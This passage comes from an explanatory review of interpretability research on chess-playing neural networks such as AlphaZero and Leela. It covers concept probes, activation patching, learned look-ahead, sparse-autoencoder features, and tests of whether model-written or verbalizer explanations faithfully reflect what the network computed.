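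The probes predicted Go terms more accurately than ordinary control words, and did so better from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. They predicted the terms best from later layers and the software-detected patterns best from early layers. Because the probes were predicting what a person had chosen to mention, this suggests that activations could help decide what a comment should be about.

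But the three best predicted terms in the paper's main table are "pincer", "joseki" (a standard sequence of moves) and "fuseki" (the opening), which all typically come up early in the game. A probe could predict them fairly well by estimating how many stones are on the board. The results for the two networks also correlated at 0.97, even though the networks had learned to play in different ways. That suggests the probes mostly picked up facts about the position that any competent Go network would encode, rather than anything specific to how one network picks its moves.

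### Why a readable concept may go unused

The number of stones is a confounder, something that tends to vary with a concept and can stand in for it. Confounders are common in chess. For instance, a player with an extra rook usually has more legal moves. If a network stores the material balance but nothing about mobility, and the two have a correlation of 0.6, a probe for mobility can still reach an r² of 0.36 by reading the material balance. Testing the probe on new positions won't reveal this, because material and mobility are correlated there too.

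A probe can also learn to compute a concept itself instead of reading it from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe does this. In chess, one could give each of the 64 squares a random label, A or B, and train a probe to predict the label of the square where White's king stands. Computing this label would not help any network play chess, so a probe that predicts it correctly must have learned the squares' labels itself. If the probe classified 90 percent of positions correctly for king safety and 85 percent for the random labels, its accuracy on king safety would be little evidence that the network represents king safety.

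McGrath and colleagues used a weaker control. They gave each position its own random number, and their probes scored zero at predicting these numbers. But no probe could predict the number for a new position, even if it were powerful enough to compute chess concepts itself, so this control couldn't have shown whether the probes were doing that. Their comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are more useful.

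They also tried to predict the value head's output, v, from concept scores:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When the inputs were only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the textbook piece values after 128,000 training steps. When the inputs were six of Stockfish 8's concepts, material and space got clear weights first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. Imbalance got a weight close to zero, even though probes could read it in the early layers. The network seems to represent imbalance but not use it in its evaluation.

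However, this method compares positions with outputs without examining the activations in between. An extra queen usually wins, so any accurate evaluator will appear to give queens a large weight, whatever it computes internally. Imbalance might get a small weight because material, a related concept, already accounts for most of its effect. The test also left out the policy head, which ranks the moves.

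### Nudging the activations

A more direct test is to move the activations slightly along a concept vector and see whether the output changes. Been Kim, a co-author of the AlphaZero studies, introduced this method with colleagues in 2018 under the name Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Pálsson gives the formula for its sensitivity score, which in chess would be

S = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε for a very small ε

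where a is the list of activations at some layer, v the concept vector and h(a) the score that the later layers compute for a particular move. S is the slope of the move's score in the direction of the concept.

Suppose the later layers score an attacking move by h = 3a₁ + a₁a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are activations, and the vector for danger to the enemy king is (0.6, −0.8). At activations (2, 1), the score rises by 4 per unit of a₁ and by 2 per unit of a₂, so its slope along the vector is S = 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = +0.8. At (4, 1), the score rises by 4 per unit of either activation, so S = 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.8. More danger to the king therefore raises the move's score in the first position and lowers it in the second. TCAV was designed for image classifiers, where it measures how often S is positive. For example, it can give the share of zebra pictures in which more "stripes" would raise the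 score for "zebra". It also compares the result with those from vectors trained on random examples, to rule out chance.

Any fault in the concept vector also affects the TCAV result. If the vector for king danger is partly a vector for material, a nudge along it changes both. One remedy is to train the vector on more carefully matched positions, for example by comparing exposed kings with safe kings when the material is the same. McGrath and colleagues took the idea of concept vectors from TCAV but did not use its sensitivity test, and they describe their results as correlations.

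They considered changing the position itself, but removing one concept can introduce another. For example, if Black's queen is pinned to the king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations avoids this, but a large change could create a combination that no real position produces, and the later layers might then respond in meaningless ways.

### Measuring importance in Elo

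Pálsson measured a concept's importance by how much Elo a Stockfish network lost when it was trained without any positions containing that concept. Each restricted network played against one trained on the full data. The thesis plots six concepts, including having an extra queen, having both bishops when the opponent doesn't, and having five pawns on dark squares. The largest loss was about 35 Elo, which means the full network scored about 55 percent against the restricted one.

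If a readable concept is an important one, the probes' accuracy should go up with these losses. These are the correlations for three types of probe:

| Measure from the probe | Linear | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| The same, minus accuracy on an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The same, minus accuracy on the restricted network | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

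Pálsson concludes that probe accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to importance because the two are only moderately correlated. The correlation for linear probes is 0.69, so their accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in importance. Subtracting the result for an untrained network didn't help. It worked better to measure how much less readable a concept became when the network had never trained on it.

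The numbers are very uncertain, though. If they are based on the six plotted concepts, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.28 to 0.96, so the true relation could be strong or nonexistent.

The experiment also measures something slightly different from use, because leaving out every position with an extra queen removes everything else the network could learn from those positions, such as how to finish off a won game. And a concept that makes an engine stronger on average may not affect a particular move. Checking whether it does requires intervening on the trained network, and even that can mislead. Pálsson cites work on language models in which researchers deleted the linear trace of a concept from the activations, but later layers recovered some of it.

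### Finding concepts without names

All these methods start from a human list of concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes how to find concept vectors without such a list.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves, because the difference might reflect something the network had learned late. AlphaZero's search then supplied the line it preferred and some lines it rejected. For each pair of lines, the researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest total weight, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfied

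v · a(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · a(rejected line, step t)

at every step t. Suppose there are two activations, and the preferred line differs from the rejected one by (0.5, 2), then (1, −1), then (2, 0). The vector (1, 0) gives 0.5, 1 and 2, so the concept is more strongly present in the preferred line throughout. The vector (0, 1) gives 2, −1 and 0, so it fails at the second step.

Most vectors found this way are useless, since they may fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore collected other positions that satisfied the same conditions for a given vector, and tested whether a weaker player could learn from them. The weaker player was an early version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final network on the best move less than 20 percent of the time. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. It learned more from the positions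 for a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage of filtering removed 97.6 percent of the vectors.

The researchers then filtered the concept vectors for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a vector if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors would survive both filters.

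Calling these concepts "novel" slightly overstates the result. The test shows that a direction is less typical of how AlphaZero's network represents human games, but grandmasters might know an idea well and rarely get to play it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles before trying new ones based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

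| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses imply an error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice the larger error, so it probably isn't just chance.

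It's less clear what the grandmasters learned. The new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The researchers used random AlphaZero positions as a control for the student network, but they had no second group of grandmasters who studied such positions. This is understandable, since only four grandmasters took part.

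The study also doesn't show that AlphaZero's network uses these vectors to choose moves. The vectors separate lines that the search preferred from lines it rejected, but the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the search would then prefer different lines.

### Explaining a concept that has no name

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. The detour leaves Black's king vulnerable because the pawn is now on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, but White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

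This explanation uses only ordinary chess words. A single move can be explained even if the concept behind it has no name. It is hard to say what this position has in common with the others for the same concept. In another of them, White moves the queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic goals, and they admit that this may not capture it fully. The description fits a large share of good chess, so it would hardly help anyone recognize another example.

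A system that has to pick from a fixed list of concepts would do worse. The researchers graphed how the new concept relates to named ones and found a positive link to White's space. A program like CCC, restricted to Stockfish 8's concepts, might therefore report that the bishop move gains space. That could be true, but a student who believed it would look for space in the next position and miss the idea behind the move.

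Feeding activations directly into a language model doesn't by itself give it words for a concept that has no name. LLAMIA and QUEEN could in principle detect such a concept, but they learned to write from texts that contain only existing chess vocabulary. A system could instead show the student several positions that score highly on the same vector, along with the best line in each, a method that seems to have worked for the grandmasters.

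## What the network computes when it chooses a move

Researchers use probes and concept vectors to look for ideas chosen in advance in a network's activations. They can also take one move in one position and trace which activations it depended on. A faithful explanation needs this second kind of evidence, and researchers have collected more of it for Leela than for any other chess network.

### Where Leela stores a later move

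Jenner and colleagues studied T82, a Leela network with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 768 activations per square. The policy head scores a move from its starting and landing squares, so the researchers guessed that the network also uses a later move's squares to store information about that move.

In their knight sacrifice puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, Black's h-pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the guess is right, the activations on h4 should matter a lot when the network chooses the move to g6.

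To test this, they used activation patching. They made an altered board that differs from the original only in that h6 is occupied, which blocks the rook and prevents the mate. They then replaced the network's activations on the original board with those from the altered board, one square in one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the knight move fell.

In the early layers, replacing the activation at h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. The most sensitive square was h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the last layers. The information that the h-file is clear seems to move from h6 to h4, where the rook will give mate, and then to g6, where the policy head can use it.

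The researchers repeated the test on about 22,500 puzzles that T82 solves and a much smaller Leela network doesn't. They measured damage as the drop in the correct move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, replacing the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. The most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, reduced them by 0.55 on average.

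T82 gives the knight sacrifice a probability of 70.7 percent, or log odds of 0.88. Reducing the log odds by 1.88 would lower the probability to 27 percent, and reducing them by 0.55 would lower it to 58 percent.

### Following the puzzle through the layers

A technique called the logit lens gives a rough picture of how the choice develops. It switches off everything that the layers after a certain point would add, and passes what is left to the policy head. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela and applied it to the same puzzle:

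| After layer | Knight to g6 | Strongest other move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | Rook to c4, 69.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | Rook to c4, 14.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | Queen to e6, 13.5% |
| 11 | 35.3% | Knight to e6, 10.5% |
| 12 | 53.1% | Queen to d3, 9.8% |
| 13 | 33.2% | Pawn to h4, 17.7% |
| 14 (output) | 70.7% | Pawn to a4, 5.8% |

The rook move to c4 attacks Black's queen, which is a simpler idea than giving up a knight for checkmate. The knight move becomes the most probable at layer 9. Its probability dips at layer 13, then more than doubles in the last layer.

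Leela's policy head normally receives only the output of the last layer, so these percentages aren't intermediate decisions by the network. They do contain chess information, however. A player that always chose the move with the highest percentage after layer 11 was rated 1117 in the researchers' tournament. The rating rose to 1356 with layer 12, 1670 with layer 13 and 2268 with the full network.

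Part of the gain at layer 12 may come from one attention head. A head has a weight for every pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in total, and each weight sets how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8 percent of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the largest weight in head 12 of layer 12 was the one from the following move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example is from h4 to g6. When they set this weight to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, although it was smaller in most puzzles.

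Another 78 of the network's 360 heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers cut the connections leading out of the square where the following move lands, but only in the heads that match the piece landing there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Cutting connections in the heads for other pieces had little effect. So T82 seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

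### Look-ahead or a familiar pattern?

These experiments are strong evidence that Leela's choice can depend on later moves, and the papers on LLAMIA and QUEEN cite them as a reason to read activations. The experiments don't show that Leela plays through a line as a person would. A knight sacrifice that opens the h-file for a rook is a standard pattern, so a network could compute that a rook on h4 would be decisive without representing Black's capture of the knight.

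The evidence about Black's reply is limited. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece, so patching can't distinguish the two moves. In the other puzzles, the square of the reply had no comparable effect, and most of the other effects were weaker too. Jenner and colleagues also selected positions where look-ahead was likely, so it is unclear how much look-ahead contributes to quiet moves.

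In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves, which the paper calls the fifth and seventh because it counts both sides' moves. Patching the landing square of the third move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe predicted the landing square of the fourth move with low accuracy, though better than on an untrained network. Cruz thinks the fourth move is near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

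The strength of the effect depended on the pattern of squares. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weak when the player's next move was to the same square as the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. These differences were similar whether the pattern came at the start of the line or later, so T82 may reuse the same mechanism at several depths. But it doesn't use one mechanism for every line, since in layer 12, head 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate and head 17 mattered more when it didn't.

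Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which T82 gave roughly equal probabilities. If one line continued with a rook move to h4 and the other with a queen move to b7, patching b7 would often make the first move of the rook line more likely. This is good evidence that T82 represents both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so lowering one raises the others.

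Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Whether Leela searches at all is also disputed, as in the LessWrong post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*. An explanation is therefore safest when its claims would be true either way. "The choice depends on what the network computed about h4" is safer than "The network worked out that the pawn has to take", which assumes that the network plans.

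### A mate that disappears in the last layers

The network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then choose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected positions, which they call "forgotten puzzles", where the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the output. In one, Black can take on f1 with the queen and force mate in two. The capture has a probability of 88.3 percent after layer 12, 30.6 percent after layer 13 and 5.8 percent in the output, where T82 ranks a queen retreat to c8 first, with 37.0 percent.

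To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on them. They found the same patterns as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In the example, the small probability left on the queen capture still depended on look-ahead, since setting the weight in head 12 to zero reduced it from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

Look-ahead may not have found every forgotten solution, because an intermediate layer can also rank the right move first for a poor reason. Early layers tend to favour captures and checks, and in forgotten puzzles 77.9 percent of the correct moves are captures and 76.9 percent are checks. The researchers also set the same weight to zero in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led after layer 13. The correct move lost the lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In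 the rest, other heads may have carried the information, or the lead may not have depended on look-ahead.

The change often comes in the last layer. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which works on each square separately. In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it.

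To see what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much each layer's policy would change a Stockfish 8 concept on average:

Δc = sum over legal moves m of π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the concept's score. Suppose a sacrifice lowers White's king safety by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 60 percent and the quiet move 40 percent has a Δc of −10, while one that gives them 20 and 80 percent has a Δc of +10. The early and middle layers of T82 favoured moves that make threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

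The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the errors. They found the direction in activation space that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 then solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. The same push recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

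This is fairly strong evidence that a preference for safe play is an important cause. But the push was large, half as long as a typical list of activations at that layer. With the push, T82 also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles in which the correct move had never led at any layer. Those puzzles had no lost solution to restore, so part of the improvement probably comes from making T82 more aggressive in general. That helps in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice, but it could hurt in ordinary games. The last layer does help overall, adding about 600 points to the network's rating.

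### What should an explanation of the queen retreat say?

A language model asked to justify the queen retreat might write that Black brings the queen back to safety. If the network chose the retreat over the mate because of a preference for safety, this comment would be close to the cause, perhaps by luck. But it would omit the most important fact about the position, that Black could have forced mate.

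An explanation of the mate would be a good answer for a student, but it can't tell us why the network, playing without search, retreated the queen.

An honest explanation of the network's choice could be: "The network retreats the queen, although taking on f1 forces mate. The capture was the most probable move until the last layer, which shifted most of the probability to quiet moves. In many similar puzzles, reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats restores the correct move." The last sentence describes a group of puzzles. Claiming that a preference for safety caused this retreat would require showing that the same intervention restores the capture in this position.

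The explanation also shouldn't say too much about c8. T82 gave 24.7 percent to a queen move to d7 and 13.3 percent to a rook move there. These numbers support a reason for preferring a quiet move much better than a reason for preferring this particular one.

### Breaking the computation into features

Patching can show that the activations on h4 matter, but not what they represent. To investigate what they represent, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. They hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Poupart made an early attempt with Leela in 2024, using contrastive sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish the best lines from inferior ones. Such features describe the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computes one feature from another.

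In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further. They trained a simpler substitute for every attention step and every feed-forward step in BT4, the larger Leela network that LLAMIA also uses. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. For a feed-forward step, the substitute computes

z = Top-30(W₁x + b₁)
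ŷ = W₂z + b₂

where x is the list of activations going in and ŷ approximates the list coming out. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers learned in training. "Top-30" keeps the 30 largest features and sets the rest to zero. The substitute for attention also shows which squares a feature draws on. A feature that is active on h7, for instance, may get most of its value from a bishop on d3.

Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the features matched a pattern. The averages were 4.15 for feed-forward features and 3.73 for attention features, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

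To trace a move, Lin and colleagues subtract one feature's contribution from BT4's own activations and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10 percent. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

One of their examples is a mate in two that appears to be the same knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway includes features for the h7 pawn's control of g6, a group of features for a rook attack on h4, and a feature in the last layer that carries this information back to g6. This fits what Jenner and colleagues found in T82. It also bears on Black's reply, since the network at least represents that the pawn guards g6.

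### A mate in one that BT4 ranks second

The paper's main case study is a position where White can take the pawn on h7 with the queen and give immediate mate, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move only 28.8 percent. It gives 35.8 percent to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1 percent to capturing on d7 with the queen. The researchers changed several things to see how the probability of the mate responded:

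| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the flow from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Mark h7 as covered by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The test with the rook is the most convincing. Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if Black's own knight on g7 weren't in the way. A feature for the rook's coverage is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its value to h7 cut the mate's probability by two thirds and weakened or eliminated several later features for a queen attack on h7. Both effects are what one would expect if the label "covered by the rook" is correct.

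The bishop's effect is smaller than one might expect, since the mate wouldn't work without it. The researchers think similar features in different layers carry the same information, so BT4 can partly make up for the loss. When they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, the probability fell to 0.7 percent. But that reverses the features instead of removing them, so it doesn't show how much BT4 normally depends on them.

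Removing the g2 pawn's feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn itself, which confirms that the feature represents the pawn. It doesn't explain why a pawn that has nothing to do with the mate matters so much. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's defence look stable, so BT4 becomes less sensitive to an immediate win. Their follow-up tests give this some support. Changing a feature for queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by 3.6 points, and marking g7 as vulnerable to Black's rook lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. Both effects are far too small to explain the jump from 28.8 to 90.6 percent.

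A faithful explanation could therefore say that BT4 would have chosen the mate without the g2 pawn. It couldn't yet say why.

### Does Leela compare its candidate moves?

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind BT4's two highest-ranked moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 7.05 percent, or about 13 shared features. It averaged 1.63 percent when BT4 rated one move much higher than the other and 8.39 percent when it rated them similarly. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17 percent.

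Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. The researchers conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel. Some of this separation follows from the network's design, though. The policy head scores each move from its start and end squares, and the influential features are concentrated on those squares in the later layers.

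The network may score each move separately, without weighing one against another, and combine the scores only at the end, when the policy head turns them into probabilities. If so, a comment such as "White rejects the rook move because the knight sacrifice is faster" would describe a comparison that never took place. But the computations aren't fully independent, because a single feature, the g2 pawn, can raise the score of one candidate and lower the scores of two others.

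### A faithful account next to an ordinary comment

For the knight sacrifice, the evidence supports an account along these lines:

1. T82, playing without search, gives the knight move to g6 a probability of 70.7 percent, and no other move gets more than 6.
2. The choice depends on the activations on h4 in the middle layers, where the rook would give mate.
3. Information from h4 reaches g6 by about layer 12, probably with the help of one attention head that does this in many similar puzzles.
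4. A rook move that attacks Black's queen leads from layer 4 to layer 8, and the last layer more than doubles the probability of the knight move.
5. It is unclear whether T82 represents Black's capture as a step in the line.

A commentator would write, "Knight to g6! The pawn has to take, and the rook mates on h4." This is shorter and far more useful to a player, but it overlaps with the account only on the importance of h4. "The pawn has to take" is true under the rules of chess, but it has the weakest support of any part of the comment as a description of T82's computation. The comment also omits the rook move that was the leading candidate in the middle layers. That move is no use to a chess student, but it is part of how the network reached its choice.

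An explanation can meet both standards if it is less specific. "Knight to g6 works because of what the rook can do on h4" is correct chess, and the patching experiments support it as a statement about the network, but it leaves out the sequence of moves.

Pathways can come closer to ordinary commentary. In a middlegame position where BT4 gives a knight sacrifice on e5 a probability of 42.7 percent, Lin and colleagues interpret the pathway to mean that the move opens the d-file for a rook, prepares a queen move to f7 and helps develop a bishop. But people chose those words after inspecting the features, and chess players are good at finding sensible reasons for a strong move. Each phrase would need a test like the one for the rook's coverage of h7.

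Most of the computation has no description. In a single position, the substitutes for BT4 have 57,600 active features (30 on each of 64 squares, in two steps for each of 15 layers). The pathway in the case study keeps the 200 most influential, about 0.3 percent. These may account for much more than 0.3 percent of the effect on the move, but the paper doesn't report their share.

The substitutes have 491,520 features, and Lin and colleagues list 21 whose descriptions they tested with explicit rules. Some of those descriptions are too broad. When the feature for the rook's coverage is active, the rule about coverage holds 99.3 percent of the time, but the feature is active on only 23.8 percent of the squares that fit the rule. The feature must also depend on something that nobody has named. The substitutes also miss some of the variation in the output of the steps they imitate, possibly as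 much as 40 percent for the hardest steps.

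## Does an explanation say more than the board and the move already give away?

Chess commentators explain engine moves without looking at a network's activations. Anyone who sees the knight sacrifice on g6 can work out that the pawn has to take and that the rook then mates, and this explanation will convince everyone who checks it. Sceptics argue that a capable writer who sees the board and the move can find a good reason for almost any choice, so a convincing reason is no evidence that the writer had access to the network. To count as evidence, an explanation would have to contain something that the writer couldn't work out from the board and the move.

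### Working back from the explanation to the move

Parfenova tested a simpler requirement on the explanations that language models give for their own moves. A reader who sees the board and the explanation, but not the move, should be able to identify the move.

Six language models each chose a move in 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess and explained it in three styles: briefly, as a calculation and as a lesson. The main tests use the explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Parfenova first masked each explanation by deleting the parts that give the move away directly. Another language model, the decoder, then had to name the move from the position and the masked text. The recovery rate is the share of moves it named correctly.

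A masked comment on the knight sacrifice might read, "This wins because the pawn has to take and then the rook mates." A decoder that plays well could infer the knight move from this. It could not reliably infer the move from "This improves White's position and creates threats," which would fit dozens of moves.

When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, the recovery rate was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the style. With Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B as decoders, it was only 0.06 to 0.10. The higher figure may have little to do with the explanations. GPT-4.1-mini had chosen these moves itself after seeing the same boards, so it could often name the right one just by choosing again. Testing it on the boards alone would have measured this, but Parfenova ran that control only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles:

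| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Explanation only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Board and masked explanation | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 0.680 | 0.737 |

With three styles per puzzle, each rate covers about 150 explanations. For Llama, the masked explanations raised the number of correct answers from 7 to 11, which could easily be chance. Leaving the move in the text raised it to 102. So the decoders could do the task when the text included the move, but the masked explanations told them almost nothing beyond what they got from the board.

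The mask in that table was fairly lenient. In a sample Parfenova checked, 57 percent of the masked explanations still mentioned pawn promotion, a strong hint in an endgame. A stricter mask, which also removed square names and words about promotion, gave nearly the same rates, 0.073 for Llama and 0.027 for Qwen.

The recovery rate doesn't prove whether an explanation is faithful. "It brings the king closer to the pawns" could be the true reason for a move but have a low recovery rate because it fits three different king moves. A writer who sees the move can always raise the rate by adding details that identify it, even if the explanation is unfaithful.

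### Why irrelevant explanations still change the choice

Parfenova also measured how explanations affect a language model's preferences among all the legal moves. A language model writes a move such as e5e6 in several tokens, and the log probability of the move is the sum over its tokens:

log P(move) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …

Qwen2.5-32B scored the moves in 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation by GPT-4.1-mini in the prompt. Each move's score is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its parts. If the model gives the first half of e5e6 a probability of 0.2 and the second half 0.5, the whole move gets 0.1.

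Irrelevant explanations changed Qwen's ranking of the correct move more than relevant ones did. In the test of brief explanations, Qwen ranked the correct move among its top three in 42 percent of the puzzles when given only the board. Adding the strictly masked explanation changed this to 36 percent, a difference that could be chance. Adding a brief explanation of a different puzzle instead lowered it to 26 percent. For the calculation style, the corresponding figures were 40, 42 and 22 percent.

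This is probably because a language model bases each prediction on everything in its prompt, without necessarily checking whether the text fits the board. The prompt also presents the borrowed text as an explanation of the current position. If that text is about pushing a passed pawn, pawn moves may become more probable even where the rook should give check. Parfenova didn't trace this mechanism, but concludes that fluent text can steer a model towards an interpretation that doesn't fit the position.

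This matters for any test in which a model or a person uses an explanation to choose a move. If the reader's choice changes, the text influenced it, but the text may still have nothing to do with the position.

Familiar chess vocabulary can mislead in a similar way. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations had a recovery rate of 0.55 when they used an expected term such as "opposition" or "passed pawn", and 0.26 when they didn't, but the share of correct moves was nearly the same, at 14 and 11 percent. In rook endings, explanations that used the expected terms also had a higher recovery rate, but slightly fewer of their moves were correct.

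All of these results come from models that play chess poorly. GPT-4.1-mini's move was legal only 51 percent of the time and correct 8 percent of the time, so many of its explanations are for illegal moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used to teach QUEEN to write, would surely do better. But if the test were repeated with strong models, a strong decoder would often find the move from the board alone, leaving the explanation little to add. Positions with several equally good moves would make a better test for such models.

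The study also involves no chess network. It measures how texts relate to moves, and Parfenova states that this is a behavioural proxy that doesn't reveal how a model reached its decision.

### Describing activations without reading them

The sceptics' objection may still apply to LLAMIA and QUEEN. Both receive Leela's activations, but a model can receive activations without reporting what is in them. Researchers have studied this problem in systems where one language model, the verbalizer, describes the activations of another, the target.

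In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first posted September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internal state but not from outside. They examined two kinds of method. Patchscopes, like SelfIE, copies the target's activation for one token into the verbalizer's own computation, usually without training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the target's activations for a whole text, so it is closer to LLAMIA and QUEEN.

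On questions that earlier work had used as tests, such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64 percent correctly and Patchscopes 38 percent, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer. The same language model also answered 64 percent correctly from the input text alone, without activations. With Ministral 8B, the version without activations did best, at 68 percent, compared with 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscopes. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything from the activations that it couldn't get from the input text.

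Li and colleagues then showed how a verbalizer could succeed by using the activations only as a copy of the input. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, a process called text inversion, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method also averaged 64 percent. A verbalizer might do the same internally, recovering the words "United States" and then using its own knowledge to answer "dollar".

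A chess network's input is the board. QUEEN's question curriculum deliberately trains the equivalent of text inversion by teaching SmolLM3 to recover the pieces and their possible moves from Leela's activations. Once the language model has the board, it can produce reasons from its own knowledge of chess, and the more of that knowledge it has, the less it needs Leela to produce them.

### Facts that only the target knows

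To find out whose knowledge a verbalizer reports, Li and colleagues taught the target facts about people who don't exist. In one version, the facts fit the names, so someone with an Italian name would probably come from Italy. In another, they shuffled the facts between people. In a third, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy. The verbalizer had to answer questions about these people from the target's activations. These are the shares of correct answers about the country of origin:

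| Facts the target had learned | No activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT did well in the first row, where a name is enough for a good guess, but it failed when the facts were shuffled and no longer fit the names. The verbalizers' answers even matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

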